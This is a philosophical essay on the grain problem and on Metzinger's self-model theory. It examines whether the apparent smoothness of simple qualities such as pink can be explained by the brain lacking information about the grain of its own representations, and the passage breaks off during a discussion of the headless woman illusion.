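# Ultrasmoothness and unrepresented grain in self-model theories of consciousness

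## The smoothness of simple qualities and the grain problem

The grain problem in the philosophy of mind is the question of how a smooth experience can be identical with, or consist in, a brain process that has many parts. A patch of colour or a steady note on a violin seems uniform, with nothing going on inside it, yet whatever carries the experience in the brain consists of separate cells that send separate signals to one another. Philosophers usually trace the problem to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), who thought it serious enough to require a change in what science counts as the basic stuff of the world.

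A less drastic answer is that a colour seems smooth because the brain has no information about how finely its own sensory states are divided, so nothing smooth has to exist. The idea draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that a theory of consciousness has to account for the apparent lack of parts, gaps or internal structure in the simplest sensations, which is called homogeneity or ultrasmoothness. If this answer is right, it may also apply to artificial neural networks, which work with rounded numbers and may have no information about the rounding.

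### Sellars's pink ice cube

Sellars's standard example is a pink ice cube. A person who looks at the cube sees pink at its surface and also all the way in, and any region she picks out, however small, looks pink too. Physics describes the same cube as a collection of particles, none of which has a colour. One can set out the argument that these two descriptions do not fit together as follows:

1. If an object is a system of parts, each of its properties consists in the parts' having certain properties and standing in certain relations to one another.
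2. The pink of the cube is uniform through and through: every region of it, however small, is pink.
3. A property that consists only in the arrangement of non-pink parts cannot be uniform in this way, because a region too small to contain the arrangement would lack the property.
4. So a system of parts can be pink, in the sense of premise 2, only if the parts themselves are pink.
5. The particles that physics describes are colourless.
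6. So a system of those particles is not pink in that sense.

Most properties of wholes cause no such trouble. No rung of a ladder is a ladder, and this puzzles nobody, because being a ladder is just a matter of how the rungs and rails fit together. The argument works only if pink is different. Sellars's conclusion also applies only to the pink that one sees. A collection of colourless particles can reflect some wavelengths of light more than others, so if "pink" meant only that, the cube would be pink and there would be no problem.

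Someone could reject premise 1 and say that new qualities appear once enough parts are combined in the right way. Sellars considered and rejected this view. Landy (2019) explains in *Sellars's Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes* that Sellars thought it would add colour to the physical world without changing anything that happens there.

Premise 2 has drawn more criticism, and several critics thought that Sellars had simply asserted it. The most relevant objection here is from C. A. Hooker (1977), whom Landy quotes at length. Hooker granted that people do not experience a colour as made up of other properties, but he pointed out that they then slide into saying that they experience it as *not* made up of other properties. This is a much stronger claim, because someone can fail to notice any parts without noticing that there are none. Rubenstein (2000), in *Sellars without homogeneity*,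 found the doctrine puzzling enough to look for a way to reach Sellars's conclusion without it.

However, in 2015 David Rosenthal developed an argument for premise 2 from Sellars's own materials, which Landy calls the boundary argument. Suppose someone tries to find a colourless part of a pink expanse. To pick out a part, they have to draw a boundary around it, on the surface or in imagination, and a visible boundary is a contrast between colours. So whatever lies inside the boundary has some colour. The same is true of any part of that part, and so on.

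Landy takes this to answer Hooker, but it seems to do so only partly. The boundary argument shows that every part one can visually mark off has *some* colour. It does not show that all these parts have the same colour, and it does not cover parts too small to mark off. Rosenthal makes the point about size when discussing physical surfaces, which look uniform but have parts too tiny to see.

In 1983, James McGilvray raised a further doubt based on grammar, suggesting that a sensation might be "homogeneously red" without being a thing that is both homogeneous and red. Landy gives the example of a freshly painted bench, which need not contain anything fresh. If McGilvray is right, the uniformity of pink could belong to how the experience occurs, and nobody would have to find a uniform object in the brain.

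### Why moving the colour into the brain does not help

The obvious response is that colour belongs to the perceiver and was never in the ice cube. There are independent reasons to think so. A white object under red light can look just as a red object does in daylight, and a person can experience red when there is nothing red in front of her.

This works only until somebody asks what the perceiver consists of. In Landy's reconstruction of Sellars's account, people begin by treating colour as a kind of stuff in the world. When they notice that it depends on the observer, they come to treat it as a state of the person. Then scientists describe the person as a system of particles too, and the pink again has no place in the description. The argument above still applies if "brain" replaces "ice cube" and "neurons" replaces "particles". *Wilfrid Sellars' Refutation of Physical Reductive Materialism*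 divides the grain argument into two stages, one about physical objects and particle systems and the other about sense impressions and systems of neurons. Sellars (1965) drew a similar conclusion in *The identity approach to the mind-body problem*, where he was inclined to think that the theory that sensations are brain states is either exciting and false or true and not very interesting.

The second stage also assumes that pink remains uniform when we relocate it from objects to the perceiver. Hooker saw no reason to grant this. Perhaps people who come to think of colour as a state of the brain should also stop thinking of it as uniform. Landy, drawing on Rosenthal, replies that we can understand colour sensations only by reference to the colours of visible things. A sensation counts as a sensation of orange because it stands between the sensations of red and yellow, just as orange stands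 between red and yellow. If the colours on which we model the sensations are uniform, we will conceive of the sensations as uniform too.

But the qualifier "as we conceive of them" leaves room for Rosenthal's reply. On his account, introspection presents sensations only through their similarities and differences, and it presents them as uniform, but it does not follow that the neural states are uniform. Landy answers, following Kant, that uniformity is a condition on representing any object of experience, including the objects that scientific theories posit, so there is no further standpoint from which the states might turn out to be grainy. Readers who do not already accept a good deal of Kant will probably side with Rosenthal. If they do, the remaining question is why a grainy state should appear uniform to the person who has it.

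Another response is to deny that there is any pink at all, in the cube or in the head. Sellars said that there obviously is, but Daniel Dennett answered in 1981 that this was far from obvious to him if "pink" means the pink of experience. Sellars's reason, as Landy reconstructs it, is that thinking a book is red because Max said so plainly differs from seeing that it is red, and that colour is somehow present in the seeing. Dennett accepted the difference but attributed it to how the belief came about. Landy concedes that the difference alone does not settle the matter, since some distinctive arrangement of colourless atoms might account for it. Even someone who denies that there is any pink still has to explain why there seems to be an even expanse of it.

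The British philosopher Michael Lockwood, in *The Grain Problem*, gives what is perhaps the clearest statement of what needs explaining. He considers a flawless note on a violin. The brain process underneath it is a messy affair: electrical potentials change in billions of neurons in the auditory cortex, ions move across cell membranes, and molecules of transmitter drift through the gaps between cells. None of this bustle turns up in the sound. Lockwood separates three difficulties here:

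- Experience is far less finely structured than its physical basis, as with the violin note.
- The structure that experience does have does not seem to match the structure of the brain, even roughly. Brain processes have a layout in three-dimensional space, for example, and no single spatial layout organises experience as a whole.
- Experience is more varied than its ingredients. A neuron in the auditory cortex is much like one in the visual cortex, but a sound is nothing like a flash, and Lockwood compares the puzzle to getting a Turner sunset out of black and white paint.

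Missing information can help explain why experience is coarser than the brain processes underlying it. It explains little about why the two differ in structure, and apparently nothing about why experience has such varied qualities. Even if a brain represented nothing about its own neurons, that would not explain why red differs from middle C.

The coarseness is harder to explain on some views of introspection than on others. Lockwood follows Bertrand Russell's suggestion that in consciousness a person knows a small piece of the physical world as it is in itself. If so, it is very odd that the neurons do not show up. It would be much less odd if introspection left out a great deal.

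### Three things called smoothness

People use the word "smooth" of experience in at least three ways, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

The ice cube illustrates uniformity across parts, meaning that every visible part of a pink area is pink. This is a claim about an expanse, and the boundary argument supports it, or at least the weaker claim that every visible part has some colour.

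Simplicity of quality means that the pink itself, this particular shade, has no components. Uniformity and simplicity can each occur without the other. A purple wall may be uniform, with every visible part the same purple, while the purple still strikes people as having some red and some blue in it. A chessboard is not uniform, but the red of a single red square may seem perfectly simple. Hooker's doubts apply more strongly to simplicity than to uniformity. He remarks that people's experience of mixing and analysing colours suggests, if anything, that colours are complex.

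Continuity in time is the claim that experience, as a process, runs without gaps. The movement in a film looks unbroken even though the film consists of still frames. The questions of whether experience has gaps, and why nobody would notice them, depend on how the brain handles time and need separate evidence. The grain problem as Sellars posed it, and the explanation examined below, concern uniformity across parts and simplicity of quality.

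### Vehicle, content and grain

Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing a representation with the thing it represents. A newspaper photograph of a plain grey wall illustrates the difference. The photograph is made of black dots of different sizes on a white ground, perhaps a third of a millimetre apart, with no grey ink.

The *vehicle* is the physical thing that carries the representation, here the array of dots. In a brain it would be a pattern of neural activity, and in a computer a set of stored numbers. The *content* is what the representation presents, here a grey wall. The *grain* is the size of the smallest separate units or steps in the vehicle, here the spacing of the dots.

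A picture's grain varies independently of what the picture shows. A picture of gravel can be printed with dots too fine to see, and a picture of polished marble with coarse dots. So the smoothness of what a picture shows is no evidence that the picture itself is smooth. The step from "the pink I see has no parts" to "my brain must contain something without parts" is therefore not valid as it stands. Sellars's defenders need a further reason for it, such as the claim that the pink belongs to the vehicle itself.

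The photograph of the wall is made up of dots, but nothing in it depicts them. If the printer stated the dot spacing in the margin, the page would represent its own grain as well as the wall.

The newspaper comparison is misleading in one respect. A reader can hold a newspaper at arm's length, but as Lockwood objects after using the same illustration, no one stands at such a distance from her own brain. Whether this objection defeats explanations that appeal to missing information is a separate question, and the three terms do not depend on the answer.

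### Four grades of access

The claim that a system has "no access" to its own grain means little until we specify the kind of access. There are at least four kinds, and a thermostat that rounds every temperature to the nearest half degree can illustrate most of them.

- Effect: the grain makes a difference to what the system does. The heating stays off at 18.3 degrees, because the thermostat rounds this up to the 18.5 on the dial.
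- Decodability: an outsider can work out the grain from the system's states. An engineer reads the log, finds only whole and half degrees, and infers the size of the step.
- Use: the system draws on information about its own grain. The thermostat stores the size of its step and ignores any change of a single step, since rounding alone could have produced it.
- Report: the system can attend to its grain and tell others about it. A person looking at an even pink wall would have this kind of access if she could pick out the separate elements of her own visual state and describe them.

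A system can have one kind of access without having the next. The rounding affects the heating whether or not anyone reads the log, and the thermostat cannot use what the engineer learns from the log. Even a thermostat that displays the label "0.5°" lacks access at the level of report, because it isn't attending to anything. People's reports can be misleading in a similar way. Someone may learn the density of receptors in the human retina from a textbook and recite it correctly, but her information came from anatomists, and her visual state might be unchanged by reading the book.

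### What the unrepresented-grain reading claims

On the unrepresented-grain reading, a simple quality such as a shade of pink seems to have no parts because the system that has the experience represents the pink but not the grain of the vehicle that carries it. The pink can therefore seem smooth even if nothing in the brain is smooth.

Effects of grain alone do not threaten this reading. They are to be expected, since every vehicle has some grain and the grain will often make a difference somewhere. It also does not matter if a scientist with electrodes can decode the grain. The reading would gain support from a case in which the grain of a person's sensory states demonstrably shapes her judgements while she can neither use information about it nor report it. It would gain more support if a person, or a system built for the purpose, acquired information about the grain of a sensory state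 and a quality that had seemed simple began to seem composite. That would be good evidence that the quality had seemed simple because the information was missing.

The clearest evidence against the reading would be the reverse case, in which someone can attend to the grain of her own sensory state and describe it, yet the colour looks as smooth to her as ever. It would also count against the reading if a colour looked speckled or composite to someone who had no information about the grain. Cases where the visual system uses information about the grain that the person can't report are harder to judge. For example, the system might take account of its own resolution when it combines signals, in ways that never reach attention. A defender could reply that the grain is missing only from what is open to attention. This might well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one above and should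 be tested as such.

Hooker's objection applies here too, and no experiment on access would remove it by itself. If the pink merely fails to seem grainy, the absence of information about grain may be enough to explain this. If the pink positively seems to have no parts, that appearance needs an explanation, and a gap in the system's information does not obviously provide one. The thermostat with its stored step size deleted has no representation of its own grain either, yet presumably nothing seems smooth to it, because nothing seems any way to it at all. The reading therefore has to assume that there is an experience of pink, and it offers to explain why that experience seems to have no parts.

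## What the self-model theory says about smoothness

The self-model theory of subjectivity is Metzinger's account of what makes a representation conscious and why human beings take themselves to be selves. He set it out at length in *Being No One* (2003). A brain represents many things that nobody experiences, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of the book, Metzinger describes ten constraints, which specify what else has to be true of a representation before its content is conscious.

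Globality means that many of a person's capacities can use the content at once. If she sees a red cup, she can attend to the red, reach for the cup and usually say something about it. Presentationality means that she experiences the cup as being there now. Transparency means that the cup seems simply to be there, because she does not notice that she is representing it. The summary also covers how experiences form wholes within larger wholes, change over time and centre on a point of view. Conscious Entities' *the ego tunnel pt 1* (2009), a blog review of a later book by Metzinger, lists the other four constraints: experience can run without live input, as in dreams; sensations vary in intensity; the features of experience must be ones that evolution could have produced; and simple qualities are homogeneous.

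Metzinger explains the self in the same way. An organism keeps a model of its own body, feelings and thoughts but cannot recognise it as a model, so it experiences its content as itself. He holds that there are no selves apart from this. He admits that this claim is counterintuitive, but the explanation of smoothness does not depend on it. He calls selfhood "a function realized by a lack of information", and it is his main example of a feature of experience that arises because information is missing.

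### The homogeneity constraint

Section 3.2.10 of *Being No One* deals with homogeneity. A year after the book, Metzinger (2004), in *The Subjectivity of Subjective Experience*, arranged seven constraints in a table and described them at four levels, from how the experience seems down to the brain. Two of them matter for smoothness:

| Level | Ultra-smoothness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Simple sensory qualities seem homogeneous | Things seem to be directly there |
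| Content | Elementary features without structure, which indicate something and involve no concepts | Introspection reaches only what a state presents |
| Causal role | Attention and the will can use the information, but thought cannot, because of a limit on memory | The causal history and fine timing of the state are unavailable to the system as a whole |
| Brain | Perhaps synchronised feature detectors, which a higher-order mechanism reads out | Perhaps coherent timing of neural responses, which glosses over the detail |

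Metzinger put question marks against both suggestions about the brain.

He calls the content in the ultra-smoothness column *presentational content*. In his account, it only indicates something, the way the oil light on a car's dashboard indicates that the oil is low. The lamp has parts, but none of them stands for a part of the engine or a portion of the missing oil. In the terms used earlier, the vehicle has a structure but the content does not.

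Metzinger labels this constraint with the words "grain problem", so he clearly has Sellars's puzzle in mind. But nothing he lists under ultra-smoothness concerns the grain of the vehicle. He discusses the hidden microstructure under transparency instead.

It is also unclear whether the constraint covers simplicity of quality or uniformity across parts. Metzinger's table describes features "without structure", which suggests simplicity. Conscious Entities explains homogeneity by saying that areas of pink consist of smaller areas of pink, which is uniformity, but adds that they are not red and white at once, which sounds more like simplicity. The table should probably count for more because it is Metzinger's own, and on that evidence the constraint is mainly about simplicity.

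### Transparency and autoepistemic closure

Metzinger defines a conscious state as transparent if the person cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that led to it. The more of those stages she can attend to, the less transparent the state is, and the more easily she can recognise it as something her own mind has produced. Philosophers often define transparency differently, by saying that people can introspect only the content of an experience and never its vehicle. Metzinger thinks this is too sweeping, because people can often introspect properties of the vehicle.

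So transparency comes in degrees. Ordinary sensory experience is his standard case of full transparency. Conscious thought is mostly opaque, since people usually notice that they are thinking. Vision can also be briefly opaque, for example while a Necker cube (a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways) flips between interpretations.

Metzinger calls the corresponding lack of self-knowledge *autoepistemic closure*. It is a built-in limit on what people can find out about their own representations by attending to them. It does not limit what they can learn from science, such as the density of receptors in the retina. Metzinger thinks the limit is useful because an animal with little time and few neurons to spare saves effort by ignoring how its perceptions come about, and is less likely to be distracted by its own internal processing when a predator attacks.

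In terms of the four grades of access, transparency excludes attention and report but mostly leaves open whether other brain processes use information about grain. Metzinger makes a stronger claim about time. He follows the psychologist Ernst Pöppel, who proposed that the brain collects events into short basic units and treats everything within a unit as simultaneous. If so, Metzinger argues, the brain deletes information about the order of its own events inside each unit, and the fine structure of physical time becomes "internally invisible". Other brain processes can't use the deleted information either. This is the clearest statement of an unrepresented grain in his summary, but it is about the timing of neural events and the experience of the present moment, and he does not apply it to pink there.

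### From a grainy vehicle to a simple quality

The unrepresented-grain reading joins the ultra-smoothness constraint to the transparency constraint. For a person looking at a red patch, the explanation runs roughly like this:

1. The patch causes activity in many separate cells, so the vehicle has a grain.
2. Together, this activity indicates a particular red at a particular place. No part of the activity stands for a component of the red.
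3. Attention and the control of action can use this result. The person can tell the red from a slightly different red beside it.
4. Attention cannot reach the processing that produced the result, or the separate cells and their timing.
5. If a coarser or finer vehicle indicated the same red, the person could not notice the difference by attending to her experience.
6. Her model of the world therefore contains a red patch and no information about any divisions in what carries the red. She does not recognise the model as a model, so the red appears to belong to the patch.
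7. The red seems to her to have no parts.

Neither constraint alone would be enough to explain smoothness. A person's experience of a checked tablecloth is as transparent as her experience of a plain one, because she has just as little access to her earlier processing in both cases. The cloth still looks checked because her visual system represents the checks. The theory uses the indicator function to explain why the content of a simple colour state has no such structure. But if she could also attend to the cells themselves, she would discover the grain that way, even if the content had no structure.

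The inference to the conclusion is the weakest point, because having no information about parts is different from seeming to find that there are none, as Hooker's objection to Sellars shows. Transparency may help a little. According to Metzinger, an opaque state allows the system to take account of the possibility that the state is wrong. A transparent state does not allow this, so a person has no cue that there might be more to the red than she is picking up, and she may treat it as complete. That seems psychologically plausible to me only if we also assume that the visual system treats whatever it does not represent as absent.

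 Metzinger does not argue for that assumption in the summary.

### If introspection went deeper

According to Stafiniak's reading notes, *Reading Thomas Metzinger* (2012), Metzinger also claims in section 3.2.10 of *Being No One* that if experience lacked homogeneity, people would be able to look into the processing behind their sensations, and the surface of the experienced world "would start to dissolve". They would experience their model of the world as a simulation that the brain keeps generating from scratch. Stafiniak had a language model revise the notes in 2026, so the quoted wording may not match the book exactly.

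This is a thought experiment, and nobody has observed such a case. A person could come to experience red as a product of her own brain while the red still looked perfectly simple, much as someone can know that a picture is on a screen without seeing the pixels. The thought experiment therefore doesn't predict that colours would look grainy.

Stafiniak's notes help separate the two outcomes. He suggests that Metzinger's "transparency" conflates phenomenal simplicity, where attention can find no further detail, with phenomenal givenness, where a thing seems to be part of the real world. Likewise, an "earlier" stage of processing could either precede the experience or constitute it. Grain depends on what makes up the vehicle, so simplicity is the part of transparency relevant to it.

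Lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows that she is dreaming, suggest that an experience can be opaque and still smooth. Metzinger gives them as his best example of an almost fully opaque state, and Stafiniak points out that a dream can have simple qualities even when the dreamer recognises it as a dream. If a red door in a lucid dream looks as smooth as a real one, recognising an experience as a representation does not reveal its grain. This is consistent with the unrepresented-grain reading, which predicts a change only when someone gets information about the grain itself. It is harder to reconcile with Metzinger's rule that opacity increases with access to earlier processing stages, unless the stages that become accessible in a lucid dream are not the ones that carry the colour.

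Stafiniak also doubts that attention could ever reach early stages directly. He thinks details of the vehicle would more likely leak into the signal and alter what the later stages represent. A person might then see speckles and take them to be on the wall.

### How much of this is Metzinger's own view

The passage on dissolving surfaces is the best evidence that Metzinger himself connects smoothness with closed introspection, but it doesn't make clear which explains the other. On the unrepresented-grain reading, smoothness results from the lack of introspective access. The quoted sentence also fits the view that smoothness comes first and leaves introspection nothing to pick out.

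Metzinger's own summary contains a rival explanation. He suggests that a person's conscious model of the world depends on a large cluster of very tightly connected neural events. A scientist could distinguish the parts of such a cluster, but for a short time the system itself could not, because it has no means of separating them. Here the indivisibility comes from the strength of the connections, whereas on the unrepresented-grain reading it comes from a lack of information. The difference would matter if engineers gave a system a record of the separate activities in its own sensory states. That record would supply the missing information but would not loosen the connections. Metzinger's suggestion concerns the whole conscious world rather than a single shade, however, so it may not be meant to explain smoothness at all.

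*Killing the Observer* argues that qualities such as red seem intrinsic, and unrelated to any function, because the brain does not directly represent its own first-order sensory representations. This explanation has the same form as the reading of smoothness, but it addresses why qualities seem intrinsic rather than why they seem smooth.

This reading is therefore a reconstruction from Metzinger's work. He provides the ideas of structureless content and closed introspection, and he apparently links them in the book. The passages above do not fully support the claim that pink seems to have no parts because nothing represents the grain of its vehicle.

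### Shades that nobody can recognise again

The limit on memory in Metzinger's table comes from the philosopher Diana Raffman, who calls it the *memory constraint*. People can tell apart far more colours and pitches than they can recognise later. Metzinger quotes her figures in *Präsentationaler Gehalt*, an essay in German on the simplest sensory contents. Ordinary listeners can distinguish about 1,400 steps of pitch across the audible range but can identify only about eighty categories, each covering some seventeen distinguishable pitches. Eighty is too high for most people, because strictly only listeners with absolute pitch can identify single notes, and the rest can at best learn to recognise intervals. For colour, Raffman cites an estimate that people can identify only about a dozen hues when judging them one at a time.

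Suppose someone sees two barely different reds, red-31 and red-32, side by side and can tell that they differ. If an experimenter takes both away and later shows her one, she cannot say which it is. Metzinger stresses that she lacks not just a word for the shade but any way of recognising it, so she cannot form a concept of it even in private.

Metzinger uses this result against a traditional notion of qualia that he takes from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which a quale is maximally simple and a person can recognise it from one experience to the next. Metzinger argues that the simplest contents mostly cannot be recognised again, and that qualia in Lewis's sense therefore cannot be the simplest kind of content. He keeps the requirement of simplicity but drops the requirement that a person can recognise the content again.

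Colours show this more clearly. Pure red, yellow, green and blue are exceptions to the memory constraint, since people can recognise them reliably, yet they also seem the simplest. A particular orange is very hard to recognise again, but to most people it looks like a mixture of red and yellow. If failing to recognise a shade made it seem simple, the orange should seem simpler than the pure colours. Similarly, two random speckled textures may be easy to tell apart side by side and impossible to recognise the next day, but neither looks smooth.

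The memory constraint therefore explains why fine shades are hard to think and talk about, but not why they seem to have no parts. Listing it under ultra-smoothness tends to hide this limitation.

One remark in the essay bears on missing information. A person may be unable to tell shade A from shade B, or B from C, while A and C look different to her. The first two pairs therefore cannot both be truly identical, yet Metzinger says that experience often presents such pairs as identical. Her visual system apparently does not distinguish shades that are the same from shades that are too close for it to separate. A discrimination threshold is not the same as grain, because noise can also set the threshold, but the pattern is similar in that the system has a limit that nothing in the experience indicates.

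### Jakab's unstructured representations

Zoltan Jakab offers a different explanation of simple qualities that does not involve memory. He asks why no description of red could give the experience of red to someone who has never had it. According to Metzinger and Walde's *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, he answers that language can convey only structure, and the sensory states involved have none. Their distinctive physical properties serve only to indicate that something is there.

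Under Jakab's test, an experience has structure if the person can discern its constituents and can have each one as a full experience without the others. Red fails because, although one can discern its hue, saturation and brightness, nobody can experience a hue that has no brightness. Orange passes, on his view, because one can experience red and yellow separately.

Jakab's proposal is about what language can express, but it extends easily to smoothness. If a state represents red without representing any components of red, that alone may explain why no components appear, even though the state consists of thousands of active cells. On the unrepresented-grain reading, the system also has no second source of information about those cells.

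Metzinger and his co-author Bettina Walde agree with Jakab that simple qualities are ineffable, but object to his explanation that this is because they have no structure. They first argue that structure would not make an experience fully expressible. Suppose red turned out to consist of two simpler experiences. A description could then convey how these combine, but the simpler experiences would be just as ineffable as red was. If they had components too, the same problem would recur, and language would never capture the whole experience at any stage. This shows that structure is not enough to make an experience expressible. It doesn't seem to refute Jakab's main point, since the elements at the bottom might still be ineffable because they have no structure.

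Metzinger and Walde next object to the word "atomic" because it suggests that a simple quality could exist by itself. They cite experiments with a *Ganzfeld*, uniform light that fills a person's whole field of view. If the light is coloured, the colour typically fades within three to six minutes. After three minutes, about 80 per cent of the reports describe a field with no colour. In one experiment, 5 of the 16 observers temporarily lost all visual experience, and one description mentions feeling blind and not even seeing black. They conclude that red needs a context and is an aspect of a larger whole, such as a seen object, rather than a building block.

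The conclusion drawn from the fading is stronger than the evidence. If the colour takes minutes to fade, people presumably do see it at first, with nothing else in view. The experiments do show that perfectly even stimulation is a poor way to produce a lasting experience of even colour. Seeing smooth red on a wall depends on changes in the signal, including those that small eye movements cause at the edges of things. So the apparent evenness of the red is not just a copy of evenness in the stimulus.

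Metzinger and Walde argue that a thing is indivisible only relative to a mechanism that reads it. We can use attention to distinguish turquoise-34 from turquoise-35 when both are in view, so each shade is an atom for attention. After a short break, we can't tell them apart in thought. They say that thought has only four fully specific atoms of colour, the pure hues, while attention has thousands. They add that practice, such as learning to paint, can change the atoms of attention.

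This fits the unrepresented-grain interpretation well, since it makes simplicity depend on what the reading mechanism can do. But the painter learns to separate shades that used to look alike, and each new shade may look as smooth to her as the old ones did, so her training does not show that anyone can attend to the grain of a vehicle.

### What the constraint asks of a system

Putting these passages together, a system with homogeneous qualities in Metzinger's sense would have to meet the following conditions:

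- It has sensory states that indicate simple features, and the content of these states has no parts.
- It can attend to these contents, tell neighbouring ones apart and use them to guide action.
- It cannot recognise most of them when they occur again.
- It cannot attend to the earlier processing behind them or to the fine timing of that processing.
- The contents belong to a single model of the world, which the system does not recognise as a model.
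- The states are already conscious.

The recognition condition is probably the easiest to drop. Metzinger describes the limit on memory as a contingent fact, and the pure hues seem smooth without it. The attention and world-model conditions exclude very simple devices such as thermostats.

The last condition causes more trouble. Metzinger applies transparency only to states that are already conscious, and says that unconscious representations are neither transparent nor opaque. He himself raises the worry that this makes the account circular. Whether or not it is circular, showing that a machine has no access to its own processing would not establish that it is conscious, because a thermostat can lack that access too.

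Metzinger does not seem to regard homogeneity as necessary for consciousness. He builds the simplest possible kind of consciousness from globality, presentationality and transparency alone. He does say that a creature with only this kind would experience a "homogeneous" world, but he means a world with no rich internal structure, which is different from seeing a red without parts. Homogeneity is also not among the six of the ten constraints that he discusses in the summary, but this is weak evidence, because he chose those six to illustrate his approach and deliberately left out his work on qualia.

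The 2004 table supports the same conclusion, because Metzinger restricts it to healthy, awake human beings. Any theory of their experience has to account for smoothness, but it does not follow that every conscious creature has it. The restriction may be provisional. Wiese (2018), in *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness*, writes that Metzinger's method can ultimately yield necessary and sufficient conditions for calling a representation conscious, though this describes a possible future result.

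There is a stronger case that transparency is necessary. Metzinger's interim conclusion is that any experience may need at least a minimal degree of it, since even a lucid dreamer, who knows she is dreaming, still takes herself to be real. But the transparency that remains in her case belongs to her self-model, so it does not show that a conscious system must also be unable to attend to the grain of the colours it experiences.

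## Arguments for and against explaining smoothness by missing information

Critics can make two objections to the unrepresented-grain reading. The first is that it explains too little, because having no information about parts is different from seeming to find that there are none. The second is that information is irrelevant, because if something smooth appears to a person, then something has to be smooth, and the brain is not.

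### Absence of representation and representation of absence

Write R(p) for "the system represents that p". Suppose a woman notices a pink raincoat in a shop window. Her situation could be any of these:

- R(weave): she walks up to the window and sees threads.
- R(no weave): she walks up to the window and sees that the coat is a sheet of plastic, with no threads in it.
- Neither: she sees the coat from across the street, cannot tell what it is made of, and does not wonder.

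She does not represent a weave when she sees the plastic or when she looks from across the street. So R(no weave) implies not-R(weave), provided that she does not represent contradictory things, but the converse does not hold. Dennett summarizes the difference by saying that an absence of representation is not a representation of absence.

The unrepresented-grain reading starts from the premise that the system does not represent grain, or not-R(grain). If pink positively seems to have no parts, the reading must also explain why the system represents pink as having no grain, or R(no grain), and nothing so far explains this.

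The notation also hides a change of subject. The brain lacks information about its own vehicle, but the pink is what seems smooth, and it usually seems to be on a wall or a coat. Written out in full, the explanation has to go from not-R(the vehicle has grain) to R(the pink has no parts). The change of subject is probably the smaller problem. If nothing about the vehicle's divisions gets into the content, and the system represents no other divisions in the pink, then not-R(the pink has parts) is also true. The explanation still has to get from there to R(the pink has no parts).

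One can reject that step. Hooker, whom Landy quotes, reported that when he examined his own concept of colour he found no simple, uniform property, only "a yawning gap bespeaking ignorance". If everyone's experience were like that, there would be no R(no grain) to explain, and missing information would be enough. But Sellars plainly thought his own experience contained more than a gap. Neither man can use his own introspection to overrule the other's, so it is worth asking whether the stronger appearance could be explained too.

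### Dennett on filling in

In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, Dennett (1992) objected to the phrase "filling in", which psychologists often use. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no receptors. C. L. Hardin, whom Dennett quotes, writes that it covers about six degrees of the visual field, enough for ten full moons in a row. Yet someone who closes one eye and stares at a plain coloured sheet of paper experiences no gap, as *Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) points out. People tend to say that the brain "fills in" the missing region with the surrounding colour. But nobody sees a hole in a plaid surface either, and Hardin stopped short of writing that the brain fills in plaid. Dennett asks why the brain would need to fill in plain blue if it can leave out the plaid.

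Dennett argues that "you don't need a homogeneous representation to represent a property as homogeneous", and compares three ways to store a coloured picture. A photographic slide has dye in every region, and a bit-map has a number for each pixel. A colour-by-numbers file records the outline of each region and one number for its colour, and it can be just as accurate as the bit-map. The file contains nothing spread evenly over the region, yet it represents the region as evenly coloured.

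Gaps have no visible borders because a person cannot perceive an edge without representing both sides of it, as Dennett (1993) remarks in *Living on the Edge*. Likewise, to see the contributions of two neighbouring cells as separate, she would have to represent each of them and some difference between them. If she represents neither, she sees no line between them. This explains well why the pink does not look speckled, but it shows only that grain is not represented, or not-R(grain).

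Dennett's own examples of apparent uniformity involve positive representation as well as missing information. He imagines a visitor walking into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Only the centre of the retina can resolve a face, so the visitor examines a few portraits at most, but she sees a wall covered with Marilyns. Dennett says her visual system generalises and treats the rest as "more of the same". That is a positive representation of the portraits she has not examined. The colour-by-numbers file is similar. The number 97 covers the whole region only because the program that reads the file applies it right up to the outline. Another program could treat the number as a sample from one point and leave the rest of the region open. So Dennett's argument establishes that a brain can represent uniformity with few resources and an uneven vehicle, but not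 that missing information alone is enough for uniformity.

Pessoa, Thompson and Noë reply that Dennett underestimated the brain's work. Some kinds of visual completion seem to involve neural activity that spreads across space, and in those cases it is wrong to describe the brain as ignoring an absence or jumping to a conclusion. Dennett had already called this a good empirical question and said it would be impressive if colour turned out to bleed slowly outwards from the lines that induce it.

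The laboratory evidence matters a great deal to theories of vision, but perhaps less to the problem of smoothness. Suppose the brain produces a separate signal, R(pink here), for each of a thousand points. It still has no signal about what lies between the points, and the thousand signals are compatible with thin grey gaps. Spreading activity makes these unrepresented intervals smaller but doesn't eliminate them, so something still has to treat the spaces between the points as pink.

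### Uniformity as a default

The simplest way to explain how missing information about parts could make a quality seem to have none is a default rule that treats what isn't registered as absent. A railway timetable lists only the trains that run, so a passenger who finds no 4.15 concludes that there is no train at 4.15. If the visual system follows a similar rule, it represents a colour as continuing wherever it registers no change in it, and a quality as simple wherever it registers no components.

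Such a rule would save a lot of effort and usually give the right answer about walls and coats. Lockwood rejects this kind of explanation but makes a point in the rule's favour. He remarks that even in ordinary perception, smoothing must partly result from specific processing, because loss of information could hardly produce it alone.

But people do not always experience missing detail as missing structure. Someone who overhears a conversation through a thick wall seems to hear people saying words she can't make out, rather than speech without words. Print that is slightly out of focus looks blurred. If the visual system always treated missing detail as missing structure, the print would look like smooth grey stripes.

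A plausible difference is that in these cases the person has some information about how limited her information is. She knows what clear speech sounds like, and her visual system has cues that the print is out of focus. With the cells that carry a shade of pink, she has no such cue. This suggests a more specific version of the unrepresented-grain reading, in which a quality seems to have no parts when three things are true:

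1. The system represents no parts in the quality.
2. It has no information that its own resolution is limited at this point.
3. It treats whatever it does not represent as absent unless it has information of that kind.

The reading as it stands supplies 1 and 2, but the default rule in 3 is an extra assumption about how the system works. A system without that rule could lack exactly the same information and have no impression of smoothness.

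### A search that finds nothing

Instead of relying on a default, the system might look for structure, find none, and conclude that there is none. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, compares this with the headless woman illusion, which the philosopher David Armstrong discussed in 1968. A woman with a black cloth over her head stands on a stage in front of a black background. The audience does not see her head, and so has a vivid impression that she has none.

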